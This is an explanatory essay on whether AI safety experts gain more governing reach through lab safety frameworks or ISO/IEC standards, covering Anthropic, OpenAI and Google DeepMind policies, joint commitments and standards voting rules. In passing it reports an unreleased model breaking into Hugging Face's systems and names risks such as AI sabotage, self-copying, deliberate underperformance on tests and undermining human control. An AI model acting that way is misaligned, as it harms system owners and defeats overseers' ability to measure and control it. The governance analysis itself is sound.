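# Lab self-regulation or open standards: which gives AI safety experts more governing reach

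## What is the choice between lab self-regulation and open standards?

AI safety experts, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, rarely have the power to make law, but they can influence rules in two other places. The first is AI companies, or labs, which employ many of these experts and write their own safety rules. The second is international standards bodies, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations agree on rules that anyone may adopt. Cihon (2019) wrote in *Standards for AI Governance*, a technical report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, that research organisations that want experts to do the governing may find that standards bodies have "greater reach and legitimacy than closed self-regulatory efforts".

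The word "may" is important because Cihon was advising researchers on where to spend their effort at a time when neither option had much of a record in AI. Three months later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by researchers at OpenAI, found little AI-specific regulation of any kind, including industry self-regulation and international standards.

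Since then the labs have moved faster than the committees, at least on the most capable models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists safety frameworks, voluntary commitments, external testing and transparency reports among the tools companies now use. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) studies safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It points out that car makers have an ISO standard to work from, while frontier AI lacks relevant standards. It suggests that voluntary commitments and work on safety frameworks may partly fill the gap.

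### Cihon's argument

Lab self-regulation means safety rules that AI developers write, apply and amend themselves, singly or through an industry group. A standards body is an organisation that writes voluntary technical or management rules by a fixed procedure. Both are mostly private rule-making, so they differ less than their names suggest. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, describe four ways in which a product standard can arise. A single public agency may write it, or several agencies may compete to have theirs accepted. Private firms may develop rival specifications until one wins the market, as Microsoft Windows did. Or a broad range of interested parties may cooperate in a private organisation that everyone recognises as the proper forum. ISO and IEC are of this last type, and together they account for about 80 percent of international product standards. A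 safety framework that one lab wrote and others copied would be more like a specification that won the market.

Cihon's case for the recognised forum has three premises, the first of which concerns expertise. Anyone who wants to change a draft standard generally has to argue in technical terms, so a single well-informed researcher can have a real effect on the text. Cihon contrasts this with United Nations expert groups, which produce only advice, and with testimony to legislatures, which may not influence the law. A regulatory agency can also favour experts, but they have to give up research to work there, whereas a committee member can keep a research job. He does not claim that requiring technical arguments removes politics. Sound technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each with different winners and losers.

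He then argues that the procedures of standards bodies settle disagreements between experts. Committees work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points and does not require unanimity. Small changes to a draft are often enough to reach it. For AI, this would help resolve researchers' disagreements about which safety methods are mature enough to write into a rule. Cihon grants that reaching consensus can take time.

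The remaining premise is that other institutions spread and enforce the resulting standards. Trade agreements, national regulations, government purchasing and large companies' demands on their suppliers can all oblige firms to follow a nominally voluntary standard. His main example of a costly standard that spread is ISO 14001, on environmental management. A certification is a third party's written confirmation that an organisation or product meets a standard. By 2017, ISO 14001 had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though the process could cost a firm more than $100,000 per facility.

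Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. The example shows that firms will pay for a certificate when regulators or customers value one, but not that the certificate prevents the harm.

Cihon also conceded that market forces give firms little reason to adopt standards for fundamental research. A customer buying a robot can insist that it be certified, but no customer is involved when a lab runs an experiment on a new training method. The further an activity is from a sale, the harder it is to get a standard adopted without outside pressure, and Cihon found no precedent for standards that govern approaches to basic research. The main trade treaty on standards does not help either, since it covers only products and the processes tied to them. This limit matters to safety experts because a lab can train a dangerous model, and use it internally, long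 before it sells access to anyone. Cihon's argument therefore has least to offer in the part of AI development where they might most want a binding rule.

Three months after the report, he added to the list in a short restatement of the case, United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*. He warned that malicious actors could ignore a voluntary standard, that businesses prioritize the standards they need to trade, and that growing political rivalry inside the standards bodies would complicate their use for AI.

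### Open and closed

Cihon compared standards bodies with "closed" self-regulation. The word "closed" narrows the claim considerably, because openness comes in degrees. It depends on who may join the drafting group, see the drafts, vote, appeal against a decision and read the finished text, and an arrangement can be open in some of these respects but not others. For example, a lab that publishes its safety framework lets anyone read it, even if no outsider saw a draft or had a vote. A standards body may let a wide range of people help draft a standard and then charge for the final document.

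Entry rules also differ between standards bodies, and sometimes between projects within the same body. In 2019, according to Cihon, a researcher who wanted to influence ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had to start with a mirror committee, which decides a country's position and nominates its experts. The American mirror committee was open to any US national materially affected by the work, for an annual fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars. International membership associations could apply to become liaisons, which may propose standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts but may not vote. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineers' association with its own standards arm, let interested individuals join its working groups on AI ethics just by asking. But only people from organisations with its advanced corporate membership could help develop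 a related ethics certification.

Formal openness also doesn't ensure broad participation. Büthe and Mattli write that anyone with a stake in a product may in principle take part in setting its standard, subject to the organisation's rules, but in practice the participants tend to be the firms that make the product or buy it as a component, and non-commercial interests are under-represented.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws the line differently from Cihon. It treats technical standards under the European Union's AI Act as a form of industry self-regulation, alongside the codes of practice that give the Act's general requirements concrete content, because industry plays a large part in shaping both. Industry does do much of the work, but a company can amend its own safety framework by its own decision and cannot do that to an ISO standard. That difference matters to the question here,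 so it seems better to keep the two apart and to ask how open any particular scheme is.

### Reach, expert control and legitimacy

In that sentence, Cihon names two advantages, reach and legitimacy, and assumes that experts should govern. All three ideas need definitions before anyone can check the claim.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) distinguishes the breadth of an international agreement, meaning how many parties take part, from its depth, meaning how strict and ambitious it is. The paper argues that every multilateral agreement involves a trade-off between the two. For example, the negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for a system of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. For AI rules, it helps to split strictness in two, which gives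 reach three parts: breadth is the number of developers a rule covers, depth is the range of their activities it governs, and force is what follows a breach. A lab's own rules should probably do well on depth, since a lab needs nobody else's agreement to regulate its research, and badly on breadth. An international standard should show the opposite pattern, but neither pattern determines how much force the rules have.

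Expert control is the degree to which people with relevant technical knowledge, rather than their employers or governments, decide the content of a rule. Experts can take part in writing a rule without having this control. A company's delegate to a committee may be a first-rate engineer who argues for whatever suits the company, and a safety researcher inside a lab may draft a rule that the chief executive later rewrites.

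A rule is legitimate to the extent that the people it affects have reason to accept it, and there are different kinds of reason. Cihon says people regard standards as legitimate because they reflect expert opinion. Büthe and Mattli put more weight on procedure, and explain standards bodies' several drafting stages, consensus rules and supermajority votes partly as ways of making the result more legitimate. Someone whom an AI system might harm could also reasonably ask for a say in the rule. These reasons can conflict, because a person who cares about having a say will count it against a rule if experts alone decided it.

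### Why either route needs enforcement

Firms follow some standards without any pressure, and whether they do depends on the structure of the problem. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish coordination problems, where each party benefits from doing what the others do, from prisoner's dilemmas, where each party can gain by making others worse off. They argue that the two call for different mixtures of private and public governance.

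Cihon built his classification on theirs. Firms follow a coordination standard, which he calls a network standard, because matching others benefits them. Wi-Fi and the dimensions of shipping containers are examples, and most international standards are of this kind. Suppose two labs each choose a format for reporting security flaws to one another, and each gets 3 points if the formats match and 1 if they do not. Once they have settled on a format, neither can gain by switching. They may disagree over whose format to use, and a committee may help them choose, but nobody has to enforce the choice afterwards.

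An enforced standard limits harm to others, and each firm gains by ignoring it, so it needs outside pressure. Pollution limits are the textbook case. Safety in AI development can have the same structure, as Askell and colleagues show, if careful work costs time and being first is worth a lot. (They are clear that the second condition may not hold. Latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers.)

Suppose two labs each decide whether to be cautious or cut corners. If both are cautious, each gets 3 points. If only one cuts corners, it pulls ahead and gets 4, while the cautious lab gets 1. If both cut corners, neither gains a lead, both run more risk, and each gets 2. The table shows one lab's points, and the same payoffs apply to the other lab.

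| This lab's choice | Other lab is cautious | Other lab cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 3 | 1 |
| Cut corners, no audit | 4 | 2 |
| Cut corners, audit with a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |

Without an audit, a lab scores one point more by cutting corners, whatever the other lab does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other lab is cautious, and 2 instead of 1 if it is not. So both labs cut corners and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. If *p* is the probability that the other lab will be cautious, a lab's expected score is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* for caution and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* for cutting corners. Cutting corners therefore scores one point more for every value of *p*, even when a lab is certain that the other will be cautious.

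If an audit takes 2 points from any lab that cuts corners, cutting corners earns 2 against a cautious rival, where caution earns 3, and 0 against a careless one, where caution earns 1. Each lab, still acting in its own interest, now prefers caution. Any penalty above 1 is enough if the audit catches every offender. If it catches only some, a penalty of 2 works only when the chance of detection is above 50%.

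Things other than penalties can also change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues list five changes that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger shared gain from caution, a smaller loss for a lab that is cautious alone, a smaller payoff for exploiting that lab, and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners. Suppose customers punish careless labs, and the payoff for exploiting a cautious rival falls from 4 to 2.5. Trust then begins to matter, because caution is the better choice if a lab thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious too.

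The labs also interact more than once, so Askell and colleagues consider the one-off game too pessimistic. If every lab responds to a breach by neglecting safety from then on, a lab that cheats gains one point now and loses one in every later round. A lab that values the next round at least half as much as the present one will therefore stay cautious. But this works only if rivals can see a breach, and they admit that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. It also requires later rounds, and very rapid progress in AI could leave the labs with something closer to a single round.

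Writing a rule down does not by itself change any of these incentives, whether the rule is in a lab's safety framework, a pact among several labs or an ISO standard. Somebody has to be able to detect a breach and penalize it. Askell and colleagues suggest, from the record of older industries, that successful self-regulation may need a public regulator behind it that can impose meaningful sanctions. Cihon likewise holds that enforcing standards takes a different set of institutions from the one that writes them, acting through regulation, contracts or certification that somebody demands.

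Standards bodies have no enforcement advantage of their own. They may be better able to draw on the power of governments and large customers, if those groups are more willing to back an ISO standard than a company's promise. Much of Cihon's claim about reach depends on that willingness, and the claim is weakest for basic research, where there is no customer to ask for a certificate. For that research, he sketched a system in which third parties would certify labs that run high-risk projects and check compliance by, for instance, monitoring in real time how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware. He acknowledged that such a regime might be novel.

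## How do AI labs regulate themselves?

Labs regulate themselves mainly through safety frameworks, which are sets of conditional promises. A lab picks a category of severe harm, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold in advance, describing what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. Staff then run evaluations, which test what a model can do. If the model has crossed the threshold, or staff cannot rule that out, the lab has to put safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Someone senior decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it, and the lab publishes some account of the decision.

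Labs have reason to set the threshold early, because once a model is finished and customers are waiting, everyone at the company has an incentive to find it harmless. A threshold set a year earlier is harder to argue with, though how much harder depends on how precise it is and who can change it.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A higher threshold applies when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop new weapons of this kind. A third covers sabotage by AI systems, and applies when an organisation relies heavily on models with enough access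 and skill to do lasting damage. The fourth covers the automation of research, which Anthropic currently tests for only in AI research.

This last threshold shows how hard it is to be precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has doubled in pace, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times a year, not 18.

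In July 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether the threshold would be crossed if other causes halved the normal rate of progress and AI tools restored it. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before, even though the tools had doubled the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

For the lowest threshold, Anthropic promises specific protections, including filters, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and red-teaming (attacking one's own safeguards to find gaps). For higher thresholds, it lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do, which is usually to make "a strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely. Earlier versions of the policy promised to keep risk acceptably low whatever rivals did. Anthropic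 now refuses to commit to following the industry-wide list unilaterally, arguing that if a careful lab stops development, careless ones will determine how fast it proceeds.

Competing labs can each gain by cutting corners, so Anthropic makes some of its promises depend on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make that argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

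OpenAI instead arranges its thresholds around three tracked categories, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, remain research categories because OpenAI does not yet know well enough how they work or how to test for them.

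OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds for each tracked category. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the development requirement whether or not the company plans to release the model.

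The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover misuse, including cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, as well as automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn its staff before a model reaches one of these levels.

### Who tests, who decides and what outsiders see

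In all three companies, specialists on the staff test and advise, and more senior people decide.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, with outside testers as it sees fit | Its own staff, with some outside testers | Its own staff, with some outside testers |
| Who advises | Staff reviewers and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Internal safety specialists |
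| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can amend the text | The board, on a proposal from those two officers | OpenAI | Google |
| What outsiders see | The policy, a log of changes and redacted Risk Reports | The framework and reports on new models | The framework and reports on new models |

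Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve it. These two also decide what to do about the models. They usually only have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. But the board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

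Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on sabotage in numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then gives reasons why the case might be wrong. A critic can therefore see which claim to dispute, but not the redacted evidence behind it. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions hide something that a safety researcher would consider important. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. The trust can request a review at other times.

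Outsiders sometimes comment anyway. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk is low. About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but this review does not focus on whether Anthropic's judgments were right.

Some of the published material is a company's assessment of its own work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 it would find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October. A dated target is useful to outsiders, but Anthropic chose the target, built the system and judged the result.

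Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who does the testing at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

### A cyber threshold at OpenAI

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so OpenAI is the better example of how a cyber threshold works in practice. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that, in December 2025, the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. It also intended to set up a Frontier Risk Council, through which experienced cyber defenders would advise its teams.

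On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of testing by staff and the opinions of experts. This is a cautious standard of proof, since OpenAI warned people without waiting to show that the model had the capability.

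Under the framework, a Critical finding requires safeguards during development. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The work was a response partly to Astra and partly to another unreleased OpenAI model, which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

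On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. To OpenAI, this meant that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the company set out stronger safeguards for its release.

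The process took 25 days from the first warning to the formal finding, and OpenAI made every decision. While it was making them, it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18. There may be good reasons to revise a rule when the first real case comes up, because the people who wrote it had never seen such a model, but doing so also lets a company fit the rule to the result it wants.

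By November OpenAI had described a more regular procedure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to others, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also says it holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so neither check seems to be automatic.

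### Promises the labs make together

A safety framework covers one company, but labs have also made promises as a group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. To join, a company must build frontier models, show a commitment to their safety and contribute to the Forum's work. The Forum publishes technical reports and briefs on subjects such as model evaluation, funds safety research, and gives members a way to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It helps companies compare practices, but does not license or penalize them.

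Also in July 2023, seven companies (the Forum's founders plus Amazon, Meta and Inflection) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have both staff and outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities before release, to protect unreleased weights, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Much of this applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. The companies did not have to set a capability threshold or say what they would do if a test went badly.

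The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. This is a strict promise, but each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

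The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, deals more with checks inside a company than with thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the signatories as President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, as is an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

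The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The steps currently have no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

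The Accord also does not name an auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could both comply while their auditors measured quite different things. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which might in time reduce the differences.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage because it avoids a government licensing system that could hold back innovation. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a lab for breaking a public promise. That would give the Accord some force, though the enforcement would come from a public regulator.

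At least one signatory has since taken a step of the kind the Accord describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic, where he is chief executive, had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. He had pledged this before the Accord existed, so it is weak evidence that the Accord changed anyone's behaviour.

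All of these arrangements belong towards the closed end of the scale. The texts of the frameworks and joint commitments are public, but none of the arrangements gives the public a vote or a right of appeal. The Frontier Model Forum is the most closed, since only developers can join and members share some information privately. The individual frameworks come next, because the companies control the drafting, though anyone can read them and Anthropic logs its changes. The 2023 commitments and the Accord are more open because they brought in a government, and the Accord adds an outside auditor, whom the company picks. The Seoul commitments are the most open, with signatories from several continents and a promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks.

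### The case for rules written inside the labs

Lab staff can examine models that nobody else has seen. They can test a model partway through training or with its safeguards switched off, and can read logs of how colleagues use it. OpenAI's experts reached a view on Astra within days, while it was still unreleased, and an outside committee could not have done this without OpenAI's permission. A lab's own framework can therefore cover research and internal use, where Cihon found standards hardest to apply. But this advantage comes from access to the model, which a lab can also give to people it doesn't employ. If embedded evaluators do get the same access as employees, they could learn much of what employees know without working for the lab.

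Labs can also revise their rules quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Five of these nine versions date from February 24, 2026 or later. After version 3.0 came out, readers noticed that its wording on doubled progress could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified 37 days later that it meant faster progress in AI.

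A company can narrow a commitment just as fast. In version 3.4, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the evidence was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That may well be right, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

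That example also shows the third advantage, which is that a lab can use details that would be dangerous to publish. An exact test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might reveal to a malicious reader which steps matter most, and a full description of a filter would help people get around it. A standard that anyone may buy has to leave such details out. However, Anthropic also allows itself to redact trade secrets. It discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason, but readers have to trust the reason unless an outside reviewer has seen the original.

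Amodei argues that good rules can spread from one lab to others without enforcement, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, and give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see and care about.

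In its policy, Anthropic describes third-party governance of all the leading developers as probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice, and it does not argue that self-regulation is enough. Until such governance exists, it suggests that independent bodies, including standards-setting organisations, might review the labs' safety arguments and hold them to high standards through voluntary schemes.

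## How is an international standard made, and is the process fast enough for AI?

ISO and IEC make standards through a fixed series of drafts and votes by countries, not companies or individual experts. A lab can change its safety framework as soon as its leaders agree, but a standards committee has to satisfy dozens of national delegations, which usually takes years. AI may have changed a great deal by the time the standard is ready to use.

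Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), part of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, would handle a rule on AI testing. According to ISO, it dates from 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, which circulates drafts and ballots. In their 2025 study *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating member countries and 25 observers. ISO lists a wide range of SC 42 work, including a vocabulary for big data, a document on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, and a report in progress on AI in health informatics.

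### From proposal to published standard

Suppose a safety researcher in Britain wants an international standard requiring developers to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and have someone outside the development team check the results. She would have to follow the Directives, the joint procedures of ISO/IEC (2026). The current edition took effect on October 5, 2026.

The proposal must come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the senior management of ISO or IEC, or one of certain liaison organisations, so she would normally start by persuading her country's mirror committee. It needs a justification, at least an outline of the text, and a named project leader. Participating members then vote on it for 12 weeks, or for 8 if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at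 least five of the approving countries must also promise to supply experts. That could be a problem here, since a country may favour a rule on dangerous capabilities but have nobody who knows how to test for them. The committee can ask senior management to relax the five-country requirement if it can show that very few countries have the knowledge.

If the subject seems too immature for a standard, the committee can register it as a preliminary item. ISO and IEC cancel the item if the committee doesn't turn it into a proper proposal within 24 months.

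Once members accept the proposal, a working group writes the first draft. Each participating country may nominate experts, who serve as individuals rather than as its official representatives, though ISO/IEC recommend that they stay in close contact with the country that nominated them. People without a nomination can attend only as guests, for up to two meetings. Much of the debate about substance happens in this group. For the testing rule, its members would have to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, who counts as an outsider, and whether developers must also test models that they use only internally.

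The group's text then becomes a committee draft, and countries have at least 8 weeks to comment on it through their mirror committees. SC 42 has to respond to every comment, and it may circulate several more drafts before its members reach consensus. (The chair can skip this stage if the experts in the working group already agree.)

The chair decides whether there is consensus. A sustained objection can block consensus only if it comes from what ISO/IEC call "an important part of the concerned interest", and the committee's leaders decide case by case who that is. The leaders have to try in good faith to resolve such an objection, but they don't have to succeed. If two delegations insist to the end that the testing rule should cover internal use, the chair can record their objection and move on, and the delegations can appeal. When it is unclear whether members agree, the chair can treat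 a two-thirds vote as enough.

ISO and IEC then put the draft to a 12-week enquiry vote among all their national bodies, including those that take no part in SC 42. A country that votes against the draft has to give technical reasons, and one that votes in favour cannot attach conditions. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and the national bodies normally hold a final six-week vote. Nobody can make technical changes after that. If the text passes, ISO and IEC publish it within another six weeks.

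The committee also sets a stability date, until which users can expect the standard to stay the same. For a first edition, this date can be up to five years away. Before then, the committee reviews the standard and decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it, and each confirmation can last up to 12 more years. The committee may also start a revision at any time. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that these new review rules would apply from May 2027.

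The comment and voting periods add up to 12 + 8 + 12 + 6 = 38 weeks, excluding drafting time. A chair who could take every permitted shortcut would reduce this to 20 weeks.

### How ISO and IEC count the votes

At both the enquiry vote and the final vote, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments.

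The table applies these rules to a committee with 45 participating members, on the assumption that no other country votes.

| For | Against | Abstaining | Votes that count | Share for | Share against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 7 | 38 | 78.9% | 21.1% | Passes |
| 30 | 11 | 4 | 41 | 73.2% | 26.8% | Fails |

Thirty countries support the draft in both cases, but it fails if three countries vote against it instead of abstaining, bringing the opponents to 11. If one of those 11 gives no technical reasons, its vote is not counted. That leaves 30 votes for and 10 against, so exactly a quarter are against the draft and it passes.

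When only participating members vote, the 25% limit on opposition is stricter than the two-thirds test, because a draft that meets it has at least 75% in favour. The two-thirds test can affect the result only when other countries vote too, because their votes count towards the limit on opposition but not towards the two-thirds. If participating members split 30 to 11, the draft would fail on their votes alone, but three observers could get it approved by voting for it, since 11 is exactly a quarter of 44. If participating members split 30 to 8, three observers could block the draft by voting against it, which would bring the opposition to 11 out of 41.

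Abstentions can leave the decision to a small number of countries. If 25 of the 45 members abstained, 15 votes for and 5 against would be enough to pass a draft. ISO and IEC encourage countries to abstain when they lack expert advice or agreement at home, and Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from the Global South often abstain. This gives more weight to countries that know the subject, which helps experts control the content. But it weakens a standard's claim to represent the world, because a standard on dangerous capabilities could in practice bind developers in countries that never took a position on it.

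### Joining without a country's nomination

An international organisation can take part as a non-voting liaison instead of going through one country. It must be non-profit, have relevant expertise, and have a way of consulting its stakeholders and reaching a common position. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote on its application must also approve it. An organisation with members worldwide or across a broad region can apply for category A status, the only kind that allows it to propose new standards. Category C is for organisations that want to help draft the text in a single working group, which they cannot lead.

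An AI company therefore can't become a liaison, so its engineers have to take part through a national body or an eligible association. Roberts and Ziosi report that MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI both have liaisons with the AI committee. They found that the committee has only weak links with the government AI safety and security institutes, which have been working out how to evaluate advanced models. That would be a serious gap for a standard on dangerous-capability testing.

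IEEE's working groups on AI ethics, which individuals could join in 2019 just by asking, have no such national layer. The British researcher could argue for her testing rule there in her own name, without first persuading a mirror committee. Roberts and Ziosi mention related IEEE work on a 2024 standard for handling bias and a project to set criteria for evaluating large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

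But easy entry for individuals means that no national delegation has committed itself to the text. Roberts and Ziosi name ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, but not IEEE, as the main standards bodies that the World Trade Organization formally recognises, so a government that wants to cite an international standard in its regulations may well prefer one from ISO or IEC. A single expert therefore seems better able to influence a draft at IEEE, though governments seem more likely to use a standard from ISO/IEC.

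### Drafting time and AI progress

Roberts and Ziosi say an ISO standard usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, depending on the track a committee chose. ISO and IEC have since abolished these tracks. Under the 2026 rules, every project has 36 months to reach the final vote, and must reach the enquiry vote six months before that limit. A project can get one extension of up to 12 months. If it misses the extended limit, ISO and IEC cancel it automatically.

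The limit should stop committees from drifting, but the process can still be slow. The limit excludes the vote on the proposal, the final vote and publication, as well as any preliminary work, which can take another two years. A project that used all the time available would take more than six years.

AI systems change quickly over such periods. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version, which counts only tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and 89 days since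 2024.

If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months of drafting.

| Drafting time | Growth if the length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | about 23-fold | about 6-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | about 11-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | about 35-fold |

At the faster rate, if a model could handle a one-hour task when drafting began, its successors three years later could handle a 512-hour task, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. A test built around one-hour tasks would by then be almost useless to a committee trying to identify dangerous models, because every model would complete it easily.

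These are extrapolations, and the longer ones deserve little trust. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had reached at least that length by spring 2026. So there is no good measurement of how fast the most capable models are improving now, and nobody knows if the trend will last another three years. A 512-fold increase in task length doesn't make a standard 512 times more out of date, but even the 35-fold increase at the slower rate would be enough to make a detailed test outdated.

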